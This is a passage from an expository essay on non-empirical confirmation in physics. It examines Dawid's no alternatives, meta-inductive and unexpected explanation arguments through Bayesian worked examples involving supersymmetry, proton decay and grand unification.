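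Dawid and colleagues also prove results about the expected number of rivals, which is the average of the possible numbers weighted by their probabilities. This average can be infinite even for a physicist who rules out infinitely many rivals and is 99 percent sure that there are at most ten. This happens if she spreads the remaining 1 percent over all larger numbers k in proportion to 1/k². Evidence can make an infinite average finite if its probability falls fast enough as the number of rivals grows, for example in proportion to 1/k, but no evidence can make a finite average infinite. Dawid and colleagues think this asymmetry fits the observation that research converges more often than it diverges.

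I would not read much into the asymmetry, because a finite average can still grow enormously.

If a physicist expects five rivals and then observes something that had one chance in a million, the expected number can rise to as many as five million. If the expected number is infinite to begin with, it may stay infinite after a failed search. This happens if there is even a small chance that the problem is too hard for anyone to find a rival, however many exist, because the probability of failure then never falls below that chance.

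### Scarce rivals or a hard problem

A small example shows how much the argument depends on the difficulty of the problem. Suppose a physicist thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a theory has no rivals and an 80 percent chance that it has nine. The theory is certain to be adequate if it has no rivals, but has only a 10 percent chance if it has nine, because it is then one of ten equally good candidates. The problem is equally likely to be hard or easy. A search for rivals always finds nothing if there are none. If there are nine, it has a 90 percent chance of missing them all when the problem is hard and a 10 percent chance when it is easy.

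Before the search, the theory's probability is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. The probability that the search fails is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.6. If it fails, the probability that there are no rivals rises to 0.2/0.6, or one third, and the theory's probability rises to 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.1 = 0.40. But the probability that the problem is hard also rises, to 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9)/0.6, or about 0.77.

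| | Before the search | After it fails |
|---|---|---|
| There are no rivals | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| The theory is adequate | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| The problem is hard | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The failed search has confirmed the theory, as the theorem requires, but it has given the physicist even more reason to think that the problem is hard. Dawid and colleagues warn about this and show that a failed search multiplies the probability of each level of difficulty by a factor that never shrinks as the difficulty rises. To rely on the argument, scientists would need to show that the failed search supports the theory more than it supports the claim that the problem is beyond current science.

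Dawid and colleagues say that this is hard to prove in general, because the answer depends on the numbers and on how one measures support. In the example, whether scarcity or difficulty gains more support also depends on the measure. The probability that there are no rivals grew by a factor of 1.67 and the probability that the problem is hard by a factor of 1.53, which favours scarcity. But the probability of a hard problem rose by 27 percentage points, compared with 13 for the absence of rivals.

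The same failed search would have raised the theory's probability from 28 to 74 percent if the physicist had known from the start that the problem was easy, but only to 30 percent if the physicist had known that it was hard. So the argument needs, in Hartmann's words, "evidence for the claim that scientists would find an alternative if there were one". Years of effort are weak evidence of this, since scientists can spend years on a problem that is too hard for them. Dawid agrees that the argument cannot provide significant confirmation alone, and he also appeals to a field's past successes, which a lack of ability would not explain.

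Kyle Stanford's work on unconceived alternatives gives a principled reason to expect that rivals are hard to find. Dellsén explains in *Should Scientific Realists Embrace Theoretical Conservatism?* that Stanford thinks scientists, past and present, have more limited imaginations than realists tend to assume. The more limited their imaginations, the weaker the evidence from a failed search for rivals. Dellsén concludes that realists should give failed searches more weight than anti-realists like Stanford do. In the model's terms, the two sides disagree about D as well as Y, so a failed search by itself will do little to settle their dispute.

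### When difficulty counts against the theory

A hard problem makes the failed search less informative, but it could also be a reason to doubt the theory. The scientists who look for rivals are often the same people who found the theory, using the same mathematics. If they are bad at finding rivals, they may also have been bad at finding the right theory. A1 excludes this possibility because it states that the failed search is irrelevant to the theory once the number of rivals is known.

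The following invented numbers show what can happen without A1. The setup is the same as in the previous example, except that the theory's chance of being adequate now depends on the difficulty of the problem as well as the number of rivals.

| Chance that the theory is adequate | Easy problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| No rivals | 1 | 0.1 |
| Nine rivals | 0.5 | 0 |

Scientists are good enough to have an even chance of picking the right theory out of ten when the problem is easy. But on a hard problem, a theory will probably fail even if it has no rivals, because scientists may have misjudged what an acceptable theory must look like and so ruled out the right one.

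Before the search, the theory's probability is 0.5 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) + 0.5 × (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0) = 0.31. The probability that the search fails is still 0.6. The probability that it fails and the theory is adequate is 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.13. The three terms are for an easy problem with no rivals, an easy problem with nine, and a hard problem with none. A failed search therefore lowers the theory's probability to 0.13/0.6, or about 0.22.

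The failed search again raises the probability that there are no rivals from 20 to 33 percent, but it makes the theory less likely to be adequate. The example violates A1, so it does not contradict the proof. Even for someone who knows that there are nine rivals, the failed search now lowers the theory's chance of being adequate from 25 to 5 percent.

These numbers give difficulty a large effect. With less extreme numbers, the theory's probability would still rise, so the illustration is no reason to think that failed searches usually count against theories. But anyone who relies on the theorem has to argue that the difficulty of the problem casts little doubt on the theory. That is easier to argue for a theory with well-understood equations than for one that experts cannot yet use to calculate predictions.

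A2 matters less because Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, proved a more general theorem that does not require the number of acceptable rivals to be independent of the problem's complexity. Dropping this requirement is an improvement, since the two may well be related. A problem with many strict requirements is hard, and few theories satisfy them all.

The sum in the proof shows why independence is not essential. If A1 holds, it is enough that a failed search becomes less likely as the number of rivals rises, averaged over the levels of difficulty. This condition would fail only if problems with more possible solutions were so much harder that scientists more often found none of them. But giving up A2 does not help the theory whose probability fell from 31 to 22 percent, because difficulty and the number of rivals were already independent in that example.

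### Whether the proof begs the question

Van Basshuysen objects to A4 and A5. An empiricist who thinks that only evidence from a theory's own domain can support it will ask why the number of rivals should affect the theory's probability, since that number lies outside the domain just as the failed search for rivals does. Van Basshuysen concludes that the proof begs the question, because it can convince only people who already accept non-empirical confirmation.

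Dawid and colleagues argue that scientists are more likely to have found the right theory if there were few wrong ones to choose from. Van Basshuysen answers that scientists do not pick theories at random, and that here they have only one theory and so made no choice. An argument that relied instead on the scientists' belief in the theory and their chance of being right would be an argument from authority, which is another kind of non-empirical evidence. The scientists themselves could hardly use it, because they would be treating their own confidence as a reason to be more confident, and they could repeat the step until they were certain.

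The other possible defence is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. In the example with nine rivals, this principle gave the theory one chance in ten. Van Basshuysen thinks the principle is inappropriate here, because scientists have reasons for believing the theory they hold and know nothing about theories that nobody has conceived.

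Dawid and colleagues' remarks on dogmatic sceptics do not answer this objection. Van Basshuysen's empiricist can have an open mind about how many rivals the theory has, or even be sure that the number is finite, and still deny that this number affects the theory's chances.

A better answer starts from the assumption that at least one theory meeting the requirements is viable. If H has no rivals, then H must be that theory. So anyone who thinks H may have no rivals, but isn't certain that H is viable, has to think H is less likely to be viable if it has rivals than if it has none. This argument doesn't rely on a lottery or on trust in scientists' judgement. It shows that it matters whether H has any rivals, but it doesn't establish that nine rivals are worse than two, as A4 requires.

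Dellsén offers an argument of this kind that avoids counting theories. If a theory is not even approximately true, some very different theory is, and scientists who found it could show by testing that it is better. If the theory is approximately true, there is no very different and better theory to find, so a search for one is more likely to fail. The argument works best where scientists can run the tests, because without them a search can only find theories that fit the existing data equally well, and even a true theory can have many such rivals.

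Van Basshuysen also offers a counterexample to the idea that fewer rivals are always better for a theory. In the example, ten theories each start with a probability of 10 percent. Five of them imply some background claim and the other five imply that it is false, so the claim has a probability of 50 percent. Scientists then rule out one of the five theories that imply it. Ordinary Bayesian updating raises each of the remaining nine theories to about 11 percent. But the probability of the background claim falls to about 44 percent, and van Basshuysen treats this drop as further evidence against the four surviving theories that imply it. Those four end up slightly below 10 percent, even though they now have fewer rivals.

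This counterexample fails because it uses the same information twice. The background claim became less likely only because scientists eliminated a theory, yet the counterexample counts that drop as additional evidence. The nine final probabilities also add up to about 1.01, but the probabilities of theories that exclude one another cannot total more than 1.

A more serious problem for A4 is that stricter requirements reduce the number of rivals without making the remaining theory more likely to be viable. The better answer to van Basshuysen depends on the assumption that some acceptable theory is viable, which an empiricist can reasonably doubt. Physicists also disagree about the requirements, so the argument can persuade only people who agree on what a theory has to achieve. Hartmann mentions, for example, that defenders of loop quantum gravity, another approach to quantum gravity, set different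 requirements from string theorists.

### Missing explanations and missing reasons

Scientists and detectives often accept a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than any other, which is called inference to the best explanation. Dawid and colleagues suggest that this inference sometimes works as a no alternatives argument. If the best explanation is the only satisfactory one, the failure to find another satisfactory explanation serves as F.

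Their suggestion bears on Bas van Fraassen's objection that the best explanation anyone has thought of may be the best of a bad lot. Hartmann replies that this depends on how good our reasons are to think the true theory is among the candidates. A failed search for alternatives could provide such a reason, as McCoy argued for eliminative reasoning.

In the lecture slides, Hartmann lets F mean that scientists have found no better explanation than H. This is weaker than finding no alternative, because it can be true even when scientists know many explanations nearly as good as H. An inference to the best explanation also usually ends with accepting the hypothesis, which takes more than a rise in its probability. Hartmann therefore asks separately whether the failure to find a better explanation raises the probability of H and whether it brings that probability close to 1.

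Philosophers use similar arguments when they defend a theory by saying that no other consistent answer to a question is known. Dawid and colleagues think the model could apply to these arguments too. But philosophical theories have no record of empirical tests, so there are no data for judging how strongly a failure to find alternatives supports a theory.

*When No Reason For Is A Reason Against* (Eva and Hartmann 2017) applies the same mathematics to missing arguments. For example, someone who knows of no good reason to think that leaving a fan on overnight is dangerous may conclude that it is probably safe. Here F means that this person has found no good argument that the fan is dangerous, and Y is the number of good arguments that exist. As before, a larger Y makes F less likely. But a larger Y now makes the danger more likely, whereas a larger number of rivals makes a theory less likely.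 One of the two brackets in the proof therefore changes sign, and F lowers the probability that the fan is dangerous. The paper's main illustration is N. R. Hanson's claim that the lack of a good argument for God's existence is a good argument against it.

Eva and Hartmann acknowledge that the same reasoning can work against the opposite claim. The number of stars in the Milky Way is either odd or even, and nobody has a good argument for either answer. If the lack of an argument counted against each answer, both would become less likely, which is impossible because their probabilities must add up to 1. Eva and Hartmann therefore limit the argument to cases where someone has beliefs about possible arguments for a claim but none about possible arguments against it. Hanson thought that claims about existence meet this condition, since the only proof people expect that there are no green goblins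 is the lack of any good reason to believe in them. Eva and Hartmann call this position controversial in the case of God. The fan example doesn't meet the condition very well either, because a safety test could provide a positive argument that the fan is safe.

In an addendum to the 2018 paper, Menon rejects the analogy between missing arguments and missing rivals. They differ in at least one way. If some acceptable theory is viable, a theory without rivals must be the viable one. But a claim can be true even if there is no good argument for it. For example, one of the two claims about the number of stars must be true, though there is no good argument for either.

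## The meta-inductive argument from past success

A failed search for rivals is better evidence if earlier theories in the same field kept passing their tests. The meta-inductive argument draws on this record in four steps:

1. Theories of a certain kind have often turned out to be viable when experimenters tested them.
2. The best explanation is that these theories usually had few rivals.
3. The new theory is of the same kind.
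4. So the new theory probably has few rivals too, which makes it more likely to be viable.

The second step needs the most defence. Dawid and colleagues point out that it is notoriously hard to find a theory that makes correct predictions rather than just fitting existing data. If many theories fit the data equally well, scientists would have no reason to expect theirs to be the one that predicts correctly. One success could be luck, but a long run of successes suggests that there were few alternatives.

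Alternatively, rivals may have been plentiful and scientists may have had a good sense of which theory to choose. The next theory would then still be likely to succeed, but the record would not indicate how many rivals it has. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) gives a version of the argument that doesn't mention rivals. In this version, regular predictive success in a field is a reason to expect similar predictions to be correct in future. This is ordinary induction, and it works equally well whether scarcity or good judgement explains the record. Dawid needs scarcity to be the explanation because he wants the record to support the same limits hypothesis as the failed search for rivals.

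### Starting probabilities from past theories

Dawid and colleagues propose applying the empirical Bayes method to theories. This method uses data about similar cases to set the starting probability for a new one, as when an insurer who knows nothing about a new driver starts from the accident record of similar drivers. Scientists have beliefs about how many rivals past theories had, based partly on how those theories fared in tests, and they can use these beliefs as starting probabilities for a similar new theory.

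Suppose again that a theory is certain to be adequate if it has no rivals and has a 10 percent chance if it has nine. A physicist who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the theory has no rivals gives it a 28 percent chance of being adequate before it is tested. The physicist then learns that eight out of ten similar theories succeeded when tested. A success rate of 80 percent implies that about 78 percent of such theories have no rivals, because 0.78 × 1 + 0.22 × 0.1 is about 0.80. If the physicist assumes that the new theory is as likely to succeed as the similar ones, its starting probability is 80 percent instead of 28.

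If the physicist had overlooked six similar theories that failed, the true record would be eight out of sixteen. The new theory would then start at 50 percent, and the chance that it has no rivals would be 44 percent.

The failures also matter because passing a test is itself evidence that a theory had few rivals. In the example, a past theory that began with a 20 percent chance of having no rivals would have a 71 percent chance after succeeding (0.2/0.28) and no chance after failing. Someone who estimated the new theory's starting chance from successful theories alone would therefore set it too high.

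Dawid and colleagues admit that their account of the argument is informal and provides "at best a partial justification" for giving the no alternatives argument practical weight.

### The no miracles argument and base rates

The meta-inductive argument resembles the no miracles argument for scientific realism, as Dawid and colleagues note. Realists argue that the predictive success of science would be a miracle if successful theories were not at least approximately true. Dawid explains success by a scarcity of rival theories instead of by truth. He also asks what to expect of a theory that nobody has tested, whereas realists ask whether to believe one that has already succeeded.

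In 2000 the philosopher Colin Howson objected that the no miracles argument commits the base rate fallacy of ignoring how common something is in the first place. Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, explains the fallacy with a medical test. A disease affects one person in a thousand. The test detects every case, but it also gives a positive result for 5 percent of healthy people. Testing a thousand people will give about one true positive and fifty false ones, so someone who tests positive has about a 2 percent chance of having the disease.

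If true theories always succeed and false ones succeed 5 percent of the time, the chance that a successful theory is true depends on how common true theories are. The chance is about 2 percent if one theory in a thousand is true, and about 83 percent if one in five is. Realists cannot simply assume that true theories are common, because their opponents deny it.

Dawid and Hartmann replied in 2018 that a field's record can supply the missing number. Let S mean that a theory succeeds and A that it is approximately true. The overall chance of success is

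$$P(S)=P(S|A)\,P(A)+P(S|\neg A)\,P(\neg A)$$

Solving for the chance that the theory is true gives

$$P(A)=\frac{P(S)-P(S|\neg A)}{P(S|A)-P(S|\neg A)} \;\geq\; P(S)-k$$

where k is an upper limit on how often false theories succeed. The inequality holds, provided P(S) is greater than k, because the denominator is at most 1. Dawid and Hartmann estimate P(S) by the fraction of tested theories in the field that succeeded. Suppose the fraction is 30 percent, false theories succeed 5 percent of the time, and true ones always do. A theory from this field then has about a 26 percent chance of being true before anyone tests it, and about 88 percent after it succeeds.

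The reply shows that the realist's argument can be valid, but not that false theories rarely succeed. Nyström stresses that realists still have to defend that claim as a separate premise.

The repair helps the meta-inductive argument less than it helps realism, because Dawid needs a much better record of past success than the realist does. The realist can accept a record with many failures, since a theory's own success supplies most of its probability. On the same figures, a successful theory is more likely to be true than false once the field's success rate reaches about 10 percent, twice the rate for false theories. An untested theory has no success of its own to add, so if 30 percent of similar theories succeeded, it has a 30 percent chance of succeeding.

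Nowry (2024), in *The Shortcomings of Extra-Empirical Justifications for String Theory*, suggests that Dawid's meta-inductive argument may commit the base rate fallacy. The argument is not fallacious in its general form, because a success rate is a base rate. It would be fallacious if it used a list of famous successes instead of the success rate.

### Carrying the record over to a new theory

Boge (2018), in *An argument against global no miracles arguments*, questions whether a field's success rate is evidence about its next theory. As Nyström retells it, Boge imagines a group of somewhat successful weather forecasters in ancient Greece. A new forecaster arrives, and people know only that she also talks about the weather. Boge thinks they could reasonably doubt her forecasts until they knew whether her methods and beliefs resembled those of the others.

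Nyström replies that someone who knows nothing else about a theory should treat it as a random pick from its field. Each test result should then change that person's estimate of the field's success rate, and so of the next theory's chance of success. For example, a physicist might think the field's success rate is equally likely to be 20 or 80 percent, which gives the next theory a 50 percent chance of success. If that theory succeeds, the 80 percent rate becomes four times as likely as the 20 percent rate, and the theory after it has a 68 percent chance. If it fails, the next one has a 32 percent chance.

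Nyström accepts that special knowledge about a theory can override this estimate, but says that critics must supply it. That is a fair answer to an objection about logical validity, but in practice physicists always know more about a new theory than its field. They know how far it extends beyond the range of earlier theories and how well they can calculate with it. Dawid himself grants that the record of past success gives little support unless we have good reason to think that the new theory shares the prospects of the old ones.

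Boge also asks whether the successes of Newton's mechanics and special relativity should have made physicists expect success from general relativity and from each of its alternatives. Nyström says that a high expectation can be reasonable even if the theory later fails. This doesn't fully answer Boge, because rival theories that disagree about the same measurements cannot all be viable, so ten of them cannot each have an 80 percent chance of being viable. Dawid has a better answer. He applies the record of past successes only to theories for which scientists have searched for rivals and found none, which would exclude a theory with nine known competitors.

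Another of Boge's arguments concerns fields in which incompatible theories succeed side by side. Suppose a field's theories fall into five equally large groups that contradict one another. Only one group can contain true theories, so a theory picked at random has at most a 20 percent chance of being true. But if half the theories in the field succeed and false ones succeed only 5 percent of the time, Dawid and Hartmann's formula puts that chance at 45 percent or more. Nyström avoids the contradiction by giving up the assumption that false theories rarely succeed.

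Dawid's argument is about viability, so it doesn't need that assumption. Boge's main example still poses a problem for it. In nuclear physics, some models assume that the particles in a nucleus interact strongly and others that they hardly interact, and both kinds have made successful predictions. A good record in such a field therefore doesn't indicate that theories have few rivals. Dawid could reply that each model works only for some nuclear phenomena and so is not viable across the whole range. But that reply implies that a few correct predictions are not enough to count a theory as a success.

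### Which theories belong in the record

The result depends on which theories count as similar, a difficulty known as the reference class problem. Particle physics has an excellent record if the class contains only the parts of the standard model, and a poor one if it contains every published proposal. The philosophers P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender argued in 2004 that nobody can count all the theories scientists have considered, or even sample them fairly. Nyström answers that a rough range for the success rate may be enough.

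Dawid proposes that the record include only theories that, like the new one, survived a serious search for rivals. Oriti's *No alternative to proliferation* states the argument similarly, requiring that the same non-empirical criteria have previously picked out theories that later passed their tests. The record then measures how well those criteria work.

Suppose the class includes only theories without known rivals, and 80 percent of them have succeeded. A new theory belongs to the class only if physicists have found no rivals to it, so their failed search is already part of the reason for giving it an 80 percent chance. A physicist who raised that figure because of the same search would be counting the search twice.

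Choosing theories by the same criterion also requires a record of that criterion's results. Naturalness is the expectation that a theory should not need extremely precise cancellations between unrelated large numbers. A defender of naturalness could apply the meta-inductive argument to its past successes. *What Naturalness Measures* (2026) discusses this defence and grants that naturalness has a real track record, but argues that the record "does not say what the argument needs".

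### Proton decay and supersymmetry

Two of the best-known disappointments in particle physics show how hard it is to count past successes and failures fairly. Grand unified theories treat the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces as aspects of a single force that separate below a very high energy. They imply that protons, which are practically stable in the standard model, occasionally decay. In the early 1980s theorists generally expected a proton lifetime of about 10<sup>30</sup> years. In 1983 the Irvine-Michigan-Brookhaven collaboration reported that it had found no decays, which implied a lifetime of at least 1.9 × 10<sup>31</sup> years.

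Dawid and Wells (2024), in *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry*, describe how physicists then lost much of their confidence in grand unification and regained it in the early 1990s. New measurements at the LEP collider suggested that the strengths of the three forces meet almost exactly at one energy if supersymmetry holds. That energy was more than a hundred times higher than the earlier estimate. Since the proton's lifetime grows with the fourth power of the energy, the predicted lifetime rose by a factor of more than a hundred million, to well beyond the experimental limit. Dawid and Wells conclude that the theorists of the early 1980s had been far too sure of their estimates.

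Supersymmetry predicts a partner for every known particle. From the late 1980s, many physicists expected colliders to find these superpartners at energies not far above those already explored. Neither LEP2, the upgraded LEP collider, nor the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) has found any. Dawid and Wells put the lower limits on superpartner masses at roughly 0.5 TeV for those that interact only through the electromagnetic and weak forces, and about 3 TeV for those that interact through the strong force, though the exact limits depend on the model. (A TeV is about a thousand times the energy in a proton's mass.)

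Nowry argues that the missing superpartners undermine trust in the meta-inductive argument. Dawid and Wells think that the LHC should have changed opinions about supersymmetry much less than it did. They calculate how confident four imaginary physicists should be in low-energy supersymmetry, starting from a judgement about the field's record. Two neutral physicists and an optimist assume that one in 40 theories that look as promising as supersymmetry turns out to be viable. A pessimist assumes slightly more than one in 100. Mathematical appeal, the link to string theory and the need to explain dark matter then raise the first three physicists' estimate to 10 percent and the pessimist's to 5 percent.

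Dawid and Wells next add more specific evidence to the model. The known particles fit the patterns that grand unification requires, and Dawid and Wells put the chance of this happening by accident at about 3 percent. They give the meeting of the three forces a chance of one in a thousand without grand unification, 20 percent with grand unification alone, and close to 100 percent if supersymmetry holds as well. The meeting of the forces therefore favours supersymmetry too, though less strongly than it favours grand unification. If there were no other possible explanations, these coincidences would make grand unification almost certain. The physicists differ mainly in how likely they think it is that each coincidence has an explanation nobody has thought of. The optimist says 1.25 percent, the neutral physicists 2.5 percent and the pessimist 5 percent.

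| Confidence in low-energy supersymmetry | Before LEP2 and the LHC | After |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 82% | 61% |
| Neutral physicist | 69% | 54% |
| Neutral physicist who doubts naturalness | 63% | 54% |
| Pessimist | 22% | 19% |

Confidence falls so little partly because of the Higgs particle's mass. Supersymmetry requires a mass below about 150 GeV, and the LHC found one in that range. Dawid and Wells give this result a 90 percent chance under supersymmetry and 30 percent under the standard model alone. They give the absence of superpartners a 50 percent chance under supersymmetry, while the standard model alone makes it certain. Multiplying these figures gives 0.45 for supersymmetry and 0.30 for the standard model alone, so the two results together slightly favour supersymmetry.

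The 50 percent figure is the weakest part of the calculation. It comes from giving half of the initial probability to split supersymmetry, in which some superpartners are much heavier than others and colliders may well detect nothing. Theorists, including Wells, developed this version between 2003 and 2005, after LEP2 had shut down without finding superpartners. If split supersymmetry received only 10 percent of the initial probability, with everything else unchanged, the neutral physicist would end at about 19 percent instead of 54.

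The starting figure of one in 40 is also a judgement rather than a count. It is far below the success rate that would make an untested theory credible, because it covers theories that look coherent but have no special support. Dawid's meta-inductive argument needs evidence that a narrower class of theories succeeds much more often.

Whether supersymmetry counts as a failure depends on which claim was being tested. The general idea survives, since superpartners could be heavier than the LHC can detect. Grand unification has likewise survived searches for proton decay, since protons could decay too slowly for those searches to detect. This biases the record toward successes, because a discovery is counted immediately, but after an unsuccessful search theorists often move the prediction out of experimental reach, and the theory is never counted as a failure.

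A fairer record would contain the predictions that physicists trusted before each test. It would count the Higgs particle as a success, and proton decay, expected in the early 1980s, and superpartners, expected at the LHC, as failures. Dawid could object that low-energy supersymmetry does not belong in the record, because physicists knew of other candidates for dark matter and so lacked a convincing no-alternatives argument. That may be right, but such reasons are easy to find after a prediction has failed. The record is informative only if physicists would have chosen the same predictions for it before the tests.

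Grand unification is harder to exclude. Dawid and Wells say that nobody has proposed another explanation for the pattern of particles or the convergence of the forces' strengths. Even if that lack of alternatives supports grand unification in general, it gave physicists little reason to trust any particular prediction of the proton's lifetime.

### Whether the argument is idle

Chall (2018), in *Doubts for Dawid's non-empirical theory assessment*, objects that the meta-inductive argument adds no support beyond what a new theory already gets from its predecessor's successful predictions. A new theory usually has to reproduce those predictions. General relativity, for example, gives nearly the same planetary orbits as Newton's theory, so observations of those orbits already count in its favour.

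The objection identifies a real danger of counting the same evidence twice, but the data and the history of how scientists predicted them are different pieces of evidence. Imagine two fields with the same data and the same new theory. In one, earlier theories predicted most of the data in advance, while in the other, theorists repeatedly made wrong predictions and adjusted their theories afterwards. It would be reasonable to trust the new theory's next prediction more in the first field. The data alone cannot justify this difference, because they are the same in both fields.

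Dawid can also point out that the record can consist of theories other than the new theory's predecessors. If several unrelated theories succeeded after scientists had searched for rivals and found none, their success is evidence of how reliable such searches are, even though the new theory does not have to reproduce their predictions.

Chall's objection is stronger when most of the record comes from one predecessor. Dawid's prime examples of success come from the standard model, and string theory would have to reproduce the standard model's predictions anyway. Physicists could list the W and Z particles, the top quark and the Higgs particle as four separate successes. But if these were all consequences of one good theory, they are much weaker evidence about the next theory than four independent successes would be. The physicist who was undecided between success rates of 20 and 80 percent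 would give the next theory a 68 percent chance of success after one success, and almost 80 percent after four independent ones.

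## The argument from unexpected explanations

A field's record is weak evidence about a theory that differs greatly from its predecessors. The unexpected explanation argument relies instead on the theory's own history, in which scientists built it to solve one problem and later found that it solved others too. String theorists cite several examples, such as a calculation of the entropy of certain black holes.

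Dawid argues that unexpected findings are more likely if the theory has few possible rivals. In a critical review of his book, the physics blog Backreaction (2015) reduces this argument to the psychological claim that people see a finding as more important if they didn't expect it.

An unexpected explanation also differs from a successful new prediction. When a theory predicts something nobody has yet observed, the observation can contradict the theory, and agreement is ordinary empirical evidence. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Dawid accepts such predictions as the gold standard of testing. In an unexpected explanation, scientists already know the problem and discover that the theory solves it. The problem may even be purely theoretical, such as a conflict between two accepted principles.

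If a theory unexpectedly solves a problem that involves data, it is easy to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a theory of ocean tides explained the known timing of small earthquakes. The earthquake records would be ordinary empirical evidence for the theory, because the theory implies them. The non-empirical evidence would be the fact that a theory developed to explain tides also explained earthquakes.

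The nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell described something similar, which he called consilience, where a conclusion drawn from one class of facts coincides with one drawn from a different class. His best-known example is Newton's law of gravity. It explained Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun to the length of its year, as well as his first two, about the shape of the orbits and the planets' changing speed. Nobody had seen a connection between these laws before. Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid (2025) point out in *Unification and Surprise* that the surprise for Whewell lay in this coincidence, not in any new fact. Whewell took consilience as a test of a theory's truth, whereas Dawid uses unexpected explanations as evidence that rivals are scarce.

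Deliberate unification does not fit Dawid's definition of unexpected explanation, because the theorist was already aiming for the additional solutions. A theorist who sets out to explain three things together, and tries ideas until one works, may owe the success to persistence.

### More problems than theories

Dawid compares the number of possible theories with the number of problems. If there are many more theories than problems, there is no particular reason to expect a theory built for one problem to solve another. But if there are many more problems than theories, each theory must solve several on average, and if only one theory is possible, it must solve them all. A scarcity of theories therefore makes unexpected explanations likely. Nobody has found a similar link between scarcity and mathematical fertility.

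A small example shows how strong this evidence could be. A field has six problems and k possible theories. Scientists build a theory for one of the problems. For each of the other five, exactly one of the k theories provides the solution, and chance decides which. The scientists' theory therefore has a chance of 1/k of solving each one. Its chance of solving at least two of the five is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)^5-\frac{5}{k}\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)^4$$

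The observation has a probability of 0.81 if there are two possible theories and about 0.003 if there are sixty, so it is about 300 times as likely in the first case.

Suppose a physicist starts with a 10 percent chance that there are two possible theories and a 90 percent chance that there are sixty. Learning that the known theory solved at least two more problems raises the chance that there are only two to 97 percent. If each possible theory is equally likely to be the viable one, the known theory's chance of being viable rises from 6.5 percent to about 49 percent. It cannot rise above 50 percent, because even if there are only two possible theories, the other is just as likely to be viable.

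The problems that the theory fails to solve matter too. In the example, every problem is solved by some theory, so if the theory solves only three of the six, one or more rivals must solve the other three. Solving three of six is still over a hundred times as likely with two possible theories as with sixty, but it rules out there being only one. A defender could reply that an unsolved problem may be one that nobody has finished working on. This is reasonable for a theory that is hard to calculate with, but it makes it harder to say how many problems the theory has failed to solve.

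A known rival theory is a more direct difficulty for the argument. MOND, a modification of Newton's laws that Mordehai Milgrom proposed to explain how fast galaxies rotate, also accounts for other regularities in galaxies. De Baerdemaeker and Dawid nevertheless reject the unexpected explanation argument for MOND because dark matter is a known alternative.

### Problems with a common root

The figure of 300 depends on the six problems being independent. A theory that explains the tides at one port will usually explain them at the next, and nobody would count that as a second success. If all six problems are connected in this way, any theory that solves one will solve them all. The observation is then certain whether there are two theories or sixty, so the likelihood ratio is 1 instead of 300.

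Dawid concedes the objection that unexpected connections may come from deeper links between the problems, independent of the particular theory. In that case, the connections are not a good reason to trust the theory.

Physicists are often unsure whether their problems share a root. The table shows the outcome for the physicist in the example at different probabilities of a shared root, assuming that these probabilities don't depend on the number of theories.

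| Chance of a common root | Likelihood ratio | Chance of only two theories, after the observation | Chance that the theory is viable, after the observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 302 | 97% | 49% |
| 1% | 64 | 88% | 44% |
| 10% | 8 | 47% | 25% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 17% | 10% |
| 100% | 1 | 10% | 6.5% |

Even a 10 percent chance of a common root removes most of the argument's force. The observation also raises the probability of a common root from 10 to 57 percent. Failed searches pose a similar difficulty, since they can support the claim that a problem is hard as well as the claim that rivals are few. Anyone who relies on unexpected explanations therefore needs a separate reason to think that the problems are unrelated. Such a reason is hard to find in fundamental physics, where physicists expect many problems to have a common source.

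### What the surprise is about

Evidence of a common root may still be valuable, since it suggests what the right theory is like. Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid develop this idea into a two-step argument about unification. First, the surprising discovery of a unified theory suggests that the viable theory, whichever it is, is unified. Second, if scientists find no other unified theories, the one they have is more likely to be the viable one.

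Let U be the statement that the viable theory is unified. Let s be the chance that some unified theory would fit the available data even if U were false. If U is true, such a theory certainly exists. Assuming that finding a unified theory tells scientists nothing more about U than that one exists, the discovery changes the probability of U to

$$\frac{P(U)}{P(U)+(1-P(U))\,s}$$

If s is 1, scientists could always have found a unified theory, and the discovery changes nothing. The smaller s is, the more surprising the discovery and the stronger the confirmation. In the paper's numerical example, U starts at about 18 percent and s is 10 percent, so U rises to about 69 percent. The theory that scientists found ends with a slightly lower probability, 66 percent, because a second unified theory might exist.

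Grand unification is a real example, in which s is about 3 percent, Dawid and Wells's estimate of the chance of an accidental fit. Castellani and colleagues calculate that a physicist who gave grand unification a 3 percent chance before finding the fit should give it a 49 percent chance afterward. But the particles fit more than one version of grand unification, so the finding supports the general idea much more than any single version. In such a case, the common-root objection changes which claim the evidence supports but does not eliminate the evidence.

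Philosophers disagree about whether unification by itself counts as evidence. Myrvold (2016) argues that unification supports a theory only when the theory makes one phenomenon informative about another. He gives tracing several phenomena to a common origin at best a limited heuristic role in confirmation. Castellani and colleagues agree as long as the evidence comes from the theory's intended domain, but they also count the discovery that a unified theory exists as evidence. They let H stand for whatever theory scientists develop, because if H stood for a particular set of equations, whether it was unified would be settled from the start and scientists could not learn it.

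Their account also helps to answer whether surprise is a fact about a theory or about its makers. The number s depends on which theories are possible, so scientists can be wrong about it. Someone who is surprised only because they know little about the possible theories has learned nothing about how likely the theory is to be true. Believers in conspiracy theories make this mistake when they are impressed that one plot explains so many separate events. Plots are so flexible that someone could have invented one to connect almost any events, so s is close to 1 and the fit is no evidence for the plot.

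By the same standard, a deliberate unification can count as evidence. Einstein wanted to reconcile Newton's mechanics with Maxwell's electromagnetism. The two seemed to rest on incompatible principles, so there was little reason to expect one theory to cover both. Castellani and colleagues argue that special relativity would have gained support from this success even without new experimental evidence.

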